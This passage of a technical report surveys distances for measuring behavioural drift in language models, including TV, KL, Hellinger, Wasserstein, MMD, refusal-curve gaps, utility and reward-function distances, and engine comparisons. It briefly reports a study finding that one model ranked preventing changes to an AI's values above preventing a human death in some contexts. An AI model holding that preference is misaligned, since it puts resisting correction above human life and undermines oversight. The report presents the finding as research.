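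Two changes with the same TV can have different KLs, even when both KLs are finite. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with a uniform one over ten outcomes. The first puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and the second puts 0.2 on each of five. Both have a TV of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but the KL is 1.075 for the first and 0.693 for the second.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance

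The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinities by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The midpoint has positive probability wherever $p$ or $q$ does, so JS is always finite, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) points out. It is also symmetric. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that JS never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.693, and reaches that value only when the distributions share no answer.

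JS violates the triangle inequality, but its square root is a metric. For the update with more refusals, JS is 0.0042 and its square root is 0.065. KL, JS and TV are all f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio $p(y)/q(y)$. According to *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017), TV is the only f-divergence that is itself a metric.

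The Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

$$H(p,q)=\Big[\sum_y\big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

Hellinger distance $H$ is a metric that ranges from 0 to $\sqrt2$, and it bounds TV on both sides: $H^2/2\le\mathrm{TV}\le H$. Some authors divide $H$ by $\sqrt2$ so that the maximum is 1, so it is worth checking which convention a published figure follows. In the example, $H$ is 0.093, or 0.066 after the division.

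For a batch of independent answers, $1-H^2/2$ is the product of its values for the single answers, so it is easy to work out how a small difference builds up. The value is 0.9957 for one answer, so for 100 answers it is $0.9957^{100}$, or about 0.65. The bracket then gives a TV between 0.35 and 0.84 for batches of 100 answers, although the TV for one answer is only 0.05.

### Distances that use the similarity of answers

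All the distances so far would stay the same if someone shuffled the labels on the three answers. They treat a shift from complying to hedging like a shift from complying to refusing. The Wasserstein distance includes how far apart the answers are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p,q)=\min_{\text{pairings}}\mathbb{E}\,[d(Y,Y')],$$

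where $Y$ follows $p$, $Y'$ follows $q$, and $d$ is the distance between two answers. The minimum covers every way of pairing the two.

Comply, hedge and refuse are placed at 0, 1 and 2. In the update with more refusals, 0.02 of the probability moves one step, from comply to hedge, and 0.03 moves two steps, from comply to refuse, so the distance is 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08. In the update with more hedging, 0.05 moves one step, so the distance is 0.05. The two updates have the same TV.

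Wasserstein distance is a metric that ranges from 0 to the largest distance between two answers, here 2. It lies between TV times the smallest gap between answers and TV times the largest, so its value depends on the scale. If the evaluator thinks refusing is much worse than hedging and places refusing at 6 instead of 2, the update with more refusals scores 0.20, while the one with more hedging stays at 0.05.

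Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the distance between answers with a kernel, a function $k(y,y')$ that gives the similarity of two answers:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(Y_1,Y_2)+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y'_1,Y'_2)-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y').$$

Here $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are two independent answers from the baseline, and $Y'_1$ and $Y'_2$ are two from the later version. The formula adds the average similarity within each version and subtracts twice the average similarity between versions, so the result is zero if the versions are identical.

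The simplest kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is then the sum of squared differences in probability. For the update with more refusals, this is 0.0025 + 0.0004 + 0.0009 = 0.0038, so MMD is 0.062. For the update with more hedging, MMD is 0.071. A graded kernel might assign a similarity of 0.5 to comply and hedge, 0.5 to hedge and refuse, and 0 to comply and refuse. This reverses the order of the two updates, with an MMD of 0.058 for more refusals and 0.050 for more hedging.

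With some kernels, MMD can also be zero for two different distributions. With the answers at 0, 1 and 2, the kernel $k(y,y')=yy'$ reduces MMD to the difference between the means. The baseline mean is 0.12, and a model that complied 94% of the time, never hedged and refused 6% of the time would have the same mean, so its MMD from the baseline would be zero. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, 2009) explains that MMD is in general a pseudometric, and is a metric only for characteristic kernels.

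The Gaussian kernel, $k(u,v)=\exp(-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is the usual choice for lists of numbers, and *An Overview of Causal Inference using Kernel Embeddings* (2024) confirms that it is characteristic. The width $\sigma$ sets how close two answers must be to count as similar. Even a characteristic kernel can give a tiny MMD for distributions that differ only in fine detail.

| Distance | Range | Metric? | More refusals | More hedging | No refusals |
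|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL | 0 to ∞ | No | 0.0153 | 0.0126 | ∞ |
| Reverse KL | 0 to ∞ | No | 0.0195 | 0.0145 | 0.0202 |
| JS | 0 to 0.693 | No | 0.0042 | 0.0034 | 0.0070 |
| Root of JS | 0 to 0.833 | Yes | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.084 |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1.414 | Yes | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.142 |
| Wasserstein | 0 to 2 | Yes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| MMD, graded kernel | 0 to 1.414 | Yes | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.028 |

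The loss of all refusals is the smallest of the three changes by TV, Wasserstein distance and MMD, and the largest by every other distance in the table.

With a few categories, an evaluator can estimate all of these distances from counts of sampled answers, but for Wasserstein distance and MMD the evaluator must also decide how similar the categories are. Whole texts are harder to compare because two long answers are almost never identical word for word. Two samples from an unchanged model would have no answers in common, so the TV estimated from counts would be 1. To compare whole texts, the evaluator needs the log-probabilities of the texts for TV, KL, JS and Hellinger distance, or a measure of similarity between texts for Wasserstein distance and MMD.

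### From tokens to whole texts

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log ratio for the whole text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging gives the chain rule for a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

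where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. An evaluator can sample texts from the baseline, compute the KL at each position and add up the results. Price and colleagues think this convenience is largely why practitioners have preferred KL.

TV has no such rule, because the distances at each token don't determine the distance between whole texts. Suppose each text has two independently chosen tokens, with a TV of 0.05 at each. If each token is a choice between two words, and the probability of one of them rises from 50% to 55%, the TV between whole texts is 0.0525. If the baseline always writes the same word and the later version replaces it with a new one 5% of the time, the TV is 0.0975. The sum of the token-level distances, 0.10 in both cases, is only an upper limit.

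Price and colleagues therefore estimate TV from whole texts, using the identity

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\Big)\right].$$

The evaluator samples texts from the baseline and computes each text's probability under the baseline, $p$, and under the later version, $q$. Each text scores $1-q/p$ if $q$ is lower than $p$, and 0 otherwise. The average score over many texts estimates the TV. In the three-answer example with more refusals, 90% of baseline answers comply and score 1 − 0.85/0.90 = 0.056 each, the rest score 0, and the expected average is 0.05. Because each score lies between 0 and 1, 600 sampled texts are enough to come within 0.05 of the true TV with 90% probability, however long the texts are.

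The number of queries needed depends on what the evaluator can get from the system. Price and colleagues define a query as sending a partial text and asking about the next token. In the table, $n$ is the length of the text, $K$ is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and $\sigma$ is the relative noise in the returned probabilities. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

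| A query returns | Queries needed | For $n=500$, $K=20$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact log-probabilities | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 |
| Noisy log-probabilities | $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | 236,000 if $\sigma=0.019$ |
| One sampled token | $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ | 2 billion |

No method can improve on the formula for exact log-probabilities by more than a constant factor. For sampled tokens, Price and colleagues could prove only that roughly $nK/\varepsilon^2$ queries are necessary, so a method that needs far fewer queries than theirs might exist. In their simulation on an artificial pair with a known TV, reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with samples as with exact log-probabilities. Rare tokens make sampling difficult on real engines. The least likely token in a typical 500-token text had a probability of about 0.0008, so an evaluator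 would need more than 1,000 samples at that position to expect to see it once. The method also requires an API that lets the evaluator write the beginning of the model's reply, because every query continues a given partial text.

Noise in the log-probabilities pushes the estimated TV upwards, so even a system compared with itself has a positive distance unless the tester scores each text several times and averages the scores. To reduce the number of queries, Price and colleagues make many rough estimates with few repeats and correct them with a small number of estimates that use more repeats. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the best fixed number of repeats needed up to 1.3 times as many queries as this method to reach the same accuracy.

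### Two engines running the same weights

Price and colleagues used their method to compare vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving open models, with both running identical weights of a small Qwen3 model. Each program generated 512 texts of 500 tokens in response to a request for a story about a robot learning to paint, sampling each token at temperature 1 from the 20 most likely. The measured total variation distance was 0.586, so the best possible guesser could identify the program from one story 79% of the time.

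Where both programs kept a token among their 20 most likely, its probability typically differed by only about 5%. But if such differences are independent, they add up over 500 tokens to a typical log ratio of $0.05\times\sqrt{500}\approx1.1$, which makes a story about three times as likely under one program as under the other. Half of the distance, 0.29, came from stories that contained at least one token outside the other program's top 20. Such stories have probability zero under the other program, so the KL divergence between the two is infinite.

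The figure also depended heavily on the conditions of the measurement:

| Condition | Measured distance |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.586 |
| Choice from the 5 most likely tokens | 0.86 |
| Choice from the 100 most likely tokens | 0.45 |
| Request for code instead of a story | 0.37 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |

The two batch figures are not strictly TVs, because only the scoring changed and the programs did not write new stories. The results also depend on how the tester obtains the log-probabilities. Both programs have a built-in function that scores a finished text, but its computations differ from those used to generate text. SGLang's function assigned zero probability to 37% of the stories SGLang had just written. Price and colleagues instead made each program write the given story again, one forced token at a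 time, and recorded each token's probability.

TV over exact texts counts a story with one changed word as a different answer, so two programs can have a TV of 0.586 without behaving very differently in any way a user would notice. The rate of refusals, errors or any other kind of answer can change by at most 58.6 percentage points, and the actual change could be close to zero. Sorting the texts into categories first cannot increase the distance. TV over whole texts can therefore detect small differences between two systems, but it is a poor measure of how much their behaviour differs in substance.

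### Log-likelihood vectors

Sampling new texts for every pair of versions is expensive when there are many versions to compare. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, use a fixed set of $N$ prompts with ready-made responses instead. Each model computes the log-probability of every response, and the resulting list of $N$ numbers is its log-likelihood vector. Subtracting the vector's mean from each entry gives a centred vector $\xi$, and

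$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\,\|\xi_p-\xi_q\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is half the variance of the log ratio across the responses. To see why this approximates KL, let $r=\ln(p/q)$. If $p$ and $q$ give positive probability to the same answers, the average of $e^{-r}$ under $p$ is 1, because the probabilities in $q$ sum to 1. When $r$ is small, $e^{-r}\approx1-r+r^2/2$, so the average of $r$, which is the KL, is about half the average of $r^2$. For the three-answer example with more refusals, half the variance is 0.0117 and the true KL is 0.0153. The error is large mainly because the probability of refusal more than doubled, so $r$ is not small for that answer. The approximation also assumes that the fixed responses come from a source close to both models.

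Oyama and colleagues checked the method against KL estimates based on the models' own answers. The rank correlation was 0.94 for pairs drawn from eight models and 0.83 in a test with 24 models and fewer prompts. This is good evidence that the method puts pairs of models in roughly the right order, but weaker evidence that its KL values are accurate, which matters more to someone setting a bound.

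The same vectors can measure the effect of changing a prompt. When Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, or repeated each prompt, each change shifted the vectors of different models in similar directions. Making both changes shifted the vectors by nearly the sum of the separate shifts, with a median error of about 6%. An evaluator could therefore measure an edit to the system prompt and an update to the weights on the same scale.

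Centring can hide a real change in behaviour. If an update made a model open every answer with the same new phrase, the log-probability of every fixed response would fall by a similar amount, and subtracting the mean would remove most of the change. Separately comparing the means from before and after the update would reveal it. The method also requires the log-probability of a text the model did not write, and Oyama and colleagues applied it only to models with public weights.

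In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), Kishino, Takase and colleagues used the same approximation on 10,000 plain texts to find out how large typical changes are. They divided the divergence by the length of the texts, so the unit is bits per byte.

| Comparison | KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
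| Same training with a different random seed | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 (median) |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
| Two models of different types | 2.2 (median) |

The larger values are more useful for ranking than for measuring KL. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so 0.44 bits per byte is more than 400 bits per text, far outside the range in which the approximation is accurate. Kishino and colleagues got consistent values from different random samples of one text collection but did not test other kinds of text.

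Their results also strengthen the case against comparing weights. Late in the training of the open Pythia models, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Doubling the number of steps therefore raised the KL by only about 15%.

### Embedding distances

Many closed models return only text, which an evaluator can compare using an embedding model, or encoder. The encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) collected one answer from each of 32 models to each of 10,000 prompts from public benchmarks. They converted every answer to 4,096 numbers. For each pair of models, they then measured the straight-line distance between the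 two answers to each prompt and averaged it over all prompts.

The resulting map was sensible. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, such as Claude or Llama. GPT-2, the oldest model, was far from all the others, at an average distance of 88.5, while the closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart. Qiao and colleagues also computed an MMD with a Gaussian kernel, treating each answer as a collection of separately embedded tokens. Its ranking of model pairs had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the simple average.

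A third distance, Gromov-Wasserstein, compares how each model's answers are arranged relative to one another and ignores which answer belongs to which prompt. It agreed less well with the average distance (0.77). An evaluator measuring drift knows which prompt produced each answer and has little reason to discard that information.

The average embedding distance is a pseudometric on the collected answers, because two different answers can have the same embedding. An encoder may also place "you can take this with alcohol" very close to "you can't take this with alcohol", since the sentences share a subject and nearly all their words. The distance does not indicate which answer is correct. Qiao and colleagues' encoder read at most 1,024 tokens, so a change near the end of a long answer would not affect the distance. A change of tone or format, however, can produce a large distance even when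 the advice stays the same.

With one answer per prompt, random sampling alone makes the average distance between two runs of an unchanged model greater than zero, and the distance is larger for models whose answers vary more. If the evaluator collects several answers per prompt from each version, they can compute MMD between the two sets of embeddings. MMD accounts for the variation within each version, so its true value for an unchanged model is zero, though an estimate from a few answers will still be noisy.

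The choice of encoder affects the scores more than the rankings. When Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other encoders, one of them 73 times smaller, the rankings of model pairs correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.93. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) measured how much older models' answers changed when the prompt was reworded. Three encoders ranked the models consistently but gave somewhat different scores. An evaluator who replaces the encoder therefore has to re-embed the stored baseline answers before comparing new answers with them.

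## Distances between fitted curves and preference functions

Total variation, KL divergence and similar measures compare distributions of answers to a single question. A fitted refusal curve covers every grade of risk, so an evaluator can measure drift over the whole range by comparing curves fitted at different dates.

### Gaps between refusal curves

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the baseline refuses a request of grade $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the same probability for a later version. With only two possible answers, the gap $|p(x)-q(x)|$ equals the total variation at that grade. Over the range from 0 to 10, the evaluator can compute the average gap $D_1$, the L2 gap $D_2$ or the largest gap $D_\infty$:

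$$D_1=\frac{1}{10}\int_0^{10}|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx,$$

$$D_2=\Big[\frac{1}{10}\int_0^{10}\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)^2\,dx\Big]^{1/2},$$

$$D_\infty=\max_{0\le x\le 10}|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

The average gap gives every percentage point the same weight, so a slight change across the whole range can outweigh a severe change at one grade. The L2 gap gives large gaps extra weight, so a gap of 0.2 over one grade counts as much as a gap of 0.1 over four grades. The largest gap depends only on the grade where the curves differ most, however narrow the affected part of the range.

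*Equivalence of regression curves* (Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2018) develops tests of whether two curves are close enough to treat as the same. It mentions using the largest gap in drug stability studies, which check whether the drug content of two batches ever differs by more than a set amount. It defines the L2 distance without the square root, which breaks the triangle inequality. For example, two successive changes of 0.1 at every grade score 0.01 each, but the combined change of 0.2 scores 0.04.

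A simpler method is to compare the fitted parameters. The parameter distance is $\sqrt{(m-m')^2+(k-k')^2}$, where $m$ and $k$ are the baseline midpoint and slope, and $m'$ and $k'$ are the later values. The table gives all four distances for changes in the logistic refusal curve. The overall refusal rate is calculated assuming that requests are spread evenly over the range, and it starts at 50% in every row.

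| Change | Average gap | L2 gap | Largest gap | Parameter distance | Overall refusal rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint 5 to 5.5, slope 1 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Slope 1 to 2, midpoint 5 | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.150 | 1 | 50% |
| Slope 10 to 20, midpoint 5 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 10 | 50% |
| Midpoint 5 to 5.5, slope 10 | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.848 | 0.5 | 45% |

### Why overall rates and raw parameters mislead

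All three gaps are larger when the slope doubles from 1 to 2 than when the midpoint moves by half a grade. Doubling the slope lowers the refusal rate from 27% to 12% at grade 4 and raises it from 73% to 88% at grade 6. The overall refusal rate stays at 50% because the fall below the midpoint exactly cancels the rise above it. A team that tracked only the overall rate would therefore miss this change, even though it would notice the smaller one caused by moving the midpoint.

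Drug researchers have the same problem when they compare curves. According to Dette and colleagues, researchers traditionally judge whether two products are equivalent by the area under the curve of drug concentration in the blood over time, or by the peak concentration. Two products can match on these measures even when their curves differ greatly.

The distance between raw parameters can also be large when the curves barely differ. At slope 10 the curve is already close to a step, with refusals rising from 8% to 92% within half a grade. Doubling the slope narrows that range to a quarter of a grade and changes little else, so the parameter distance is 10 while the average gap between the curves is only 0.007. Taking logarithms of the slopes doesn't solve the problem, because changes from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 20 would then count as equal, even though the average gaps differ by a factor of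 ten.

The parameter distance also depends on units. If the evaluator graded risk from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the midpoint would move from 50 to 55 and the doubled slope would go from 0.1 to 0.2. The midpoint change would then be 50 times the slope change instead of half of it, although the model's behaviour was the same. The three gaps would be the same on either scale. They can also compare curves of different shapes, such as a plain logistic curve and one that levels off above zero, which have different numbers of parameters. Parameters are still useful for describing a change, because "the midpoint rose by half a grade" is more informative than "the average gap is 0.049".

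The last two rows show how much the measured drift depends on the choice of gap. Moving the midpoint by half a grade produces almost the same average gap for a steep curve as for a gentle one, but the steep curve's refusal rate at grade 5.25 falls from 92% to 8%. Doubling the slope from 10 to 20 produces a largest gap of 0.150, about a tenth of a grade from the midpoint. On a test with whole-number grades, the largest observed gap would be 0.00005. The largest gap between two fitted curves may therefore lie between the tested grades, where its size depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

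### Putting two utility functions on the same scale

Utility functions have to be put on a common scale before they are compared, because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. In the Thurstonian model, choice probabilities depend only on $z$, the difference between two mean utilities divided by its standard deviation. A constant added to every utility cancels in the subtraction, and a change of unit cancels in the division. Suppose the fitted utilities of three outcomes are 0, 1 and 3 at the baseline and 10, 12 and 16 later, and the standard deviations have doubled. Each utility has changed by at least 10, but the two functions predict the same choice probabilities.

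Anchoring fixes the zero point by setting the utility of one reference outcome to zero. This is easy to interpret, but if only the reference outcome's utility rises, all the others appear to fall by the same amount. Subtracting the average utility instead reduces this effect. With 50 outcomes, a rise of 5 in one utility lowers the other 49 by only 0.1 each.

Dividing the utilities by their own spread, as many analysts would, can hide real drift. Suppose an update triples the differences between the means and leaves the noise the same. A choice with $z=0.8$ now has $z=2.4$, so the model picks its preferred option 99% of the time instead of 79%. Dividing by the spread removes the factor of three and makes the two functions look identical. The evaluator can keep this kind of change visible by setting the unit from the noise instead, for example by making the average variance equal to 1.

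Mazeika and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity of their utilities, which is 1 for two proportional lists of numbers and −1 for exact opposites. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the unit, but it does depend on the zero point. For example, the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 rank three outcomes in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.71. It becomes 0.99 after adding 10 to every number, and −1 after subtracting each list's average. A published cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the zero was.

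An evaluator can avoid depending on a preference function's zero point and unit by comparing predicted choices. Each fitted function gives a probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$, and the distance is the average absolute difference in these probabilities over all pairs. This is an average total variation, so it has the same meaning as the average gap between refusal curves. It is less helpful for finding which outcomes changed, because a change in one outcome affects every pair that includes it.

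### What rank correlation keeps and discards

Rank correlation compares only the order of the outcomes. If $d_i$ is the number of places outcome $i$ moves in a ranking of $n$ outcomes, then Spearman's rank correlation, assuming no ties, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It needs no anchor, because shifting or stretching the utilities doesn't change their order. But it also misses any change in the gaps between utilities that preserves the order. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and utilities of 0, 1 and 20 have a rank correlation of 1, although the second set implies a far stronger preference for the third outcome. Rank correlation can also fall when the model's choices have barely changed, because two nearly tied outcomes can swap places.

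A high rank correlation over a long list can also hide a complete reversal within a short section of it. If 14 neighbouring outcomes in a ranking of 50 reverse their order and the rest stay in place, the squared rank changes add up to 910, so $\rho$ is still 0.956.

### The same models in five contexts

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) fitted utility functions to five models in five contexts. In four of the contexts, the model had to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The fifth was a neutral prompt with only the question. The 50 outcomes covered human life, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own survival. Every model compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders, ten times per order in each context, and could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

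The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. They chose not to standardise each context separately because the average might shift between contexts, and standardising would then mix real changes with that shift.

The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96. All the models broadly ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. Rankings within categories were much less stable. For the human-life outcomes, the correlation between the two most different contexts was 0.42 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B. Overall, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

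Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the exchange rates between outcomes varied across the five contexts. They calculated each rate as the absolute value of one outcome's utility divided by another's, then divided the largest rate for each pair by the smallest. Averaged over the models, this ratio was 2.47 for the median pair. It was lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.69, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.68. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

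These factors overstate the typical change, which was a factor of 1.55 between two contexts. The largest of five noisy estimates exceeds the smallest even if nothing has changed. A ratio also becomes very large when the outcome in the denominator is worth almost the same as "no change", which may explain some of the extreme cases, such as the 5% of pairs that varied by a factor of more than 155 in Mistral Small 4. The ratios also ignore signs, so an outcome that went from slightly good to slightly bad could appear unchanged.

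Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates differently, without an anchor. They fit $U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$ to the utility of $N$ units of a good $X$, then find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. Shifting or rescaling all the utilities leaves those quantities unchanged. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the quantities depend exponentially on the utilities, so a small error in the fit can produce an extreme rate. For example, if $a$ is 0.5 for both goods, a difference of 1 in $b$ changes the exchange rate by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

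When Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries by traits such as culture and democracy, changing the context altered its choices significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the temperature. In the utility experiment, the neutral prompt was the second most unusual of the five contexts, so it does not represent their average well. An evaluator who wants to measure drift should fit a separate function in each context that matters and compare it with the baseline for that context. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives a related reason for caution, which is that a single utility function can express only one ordering.

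### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out in more detail which differences between preference functions matter. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn reward in a decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a next state $s'$ with some probability, and receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the average discounted sum of the rewards it earns.

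Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how much they differ. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 produces a huge difference without changing how policies rank. Reversing the signs of tiny rewards turns the best policy into the worst, yet the difference is tiny. A better distance removes the differences that cannot affect the ordering of policies, normalises the size, and then measures what is left.

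One difference to remove is potential shaping. This adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. For example, a robot might earn a bonus for every step towards its goal and pay it back for every step away. Over a whole run, the added terms are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0).$$

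The terms added by potential shaping cancel along a trajectory, except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Redistributing reward among next states is also harmless. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 for one and 0 for the other are equivalent on average to a reward of 1 for each. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

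### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first such distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They wanted to compare reward functions directly because observing a trained system can be misleading. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It chooses correctly while A is available, but picks C, the user's last choice, when A is not. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these distances also avoid the need to train a policy, provided that the true rewards are available. In a drift measurement, the baseline would take the place of the true rewards.

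EPIC removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random. Raising $\Phi(s)$ lowers the original reward by some amount, and the term $-R(s,A,S')$ adds the same amount back. The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ does the same for $\Phi(s')$. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), what remains is $\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)]-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$, which is zero when $S$ and $S'$ follow the same distribution.

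EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. This correlation is unaffected by shifts and positive scaling but, unlike rank correlation, depends on the sizes of the differences between rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

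Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If a system follows the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$, the return it loses, as measured by $R_A$, is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$\|R_A\|_2$ is the overall size of the rewards. $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as high as 4,096. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and every reward is 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed 40, and with $K$ at 4,096 the bound falls below 40 only when the distance is under about 0.00003. The bound is so loose that it is more useful for showing that regret vanishes as the distance approaches zero than for interpreting a distance of 0.05. In practice EPIC did better than the bound suggests, and Gleave and colleagues found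 that it predicted the performance of trained policies.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-wrote, makes two main objections to EPIC. First, EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, but *STARC* argues that the loss should be compared with the range from the worst return to the best. If the best possible policy earns only 1 more than the worst, losing 0.9 is nearly a total failure, even though the rewards could be in the thousands. Second, *STARC* shows that EPIC can give a positive distance to two reward functions that order all policies identically.

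They define two properties that a distance $d$ should have. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under $R_1$. The distance is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

Soundness therefore ensures that when the distance is small, optimising for $R_2$ cannot lose much of the reward available under $R_1$. The distance is complete if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least $L$ times the same product. A large distance then guarantees that a serious loss is possible.

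Every STARC metric is sound and complete. To compute one, the evaluator removes potential shaping and redistribution from both reward functions in one step, divides each result by a measure of its size, and takes the distance between the two. One way to remove them is to pick a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute the value $V(s)$ of each state under it. The adjusted reward is then the average of $R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S')$ over the possible next states $S'$.

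Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference, so all policies get the same reward. STARC avoids this limit by fixing the environment, so its distances depend on how actions lead to states. EPIC's distance doesn't depend on this, which is an advantage if the system may later operate in a different environment.

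Any two distances that are sound and complete agree up to constant factors, but they can still differ greatly in practice. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same measures of size and distance. Changing those measures raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and another choice of measures lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

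Estimating the distance from samples can also introduce large errors. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a version that differed only by potential shaping. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. The estimates still put four altered reward functions in the expected order, but they would have been badly wrong as absolute measures of change.

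### Applying these results to a language model

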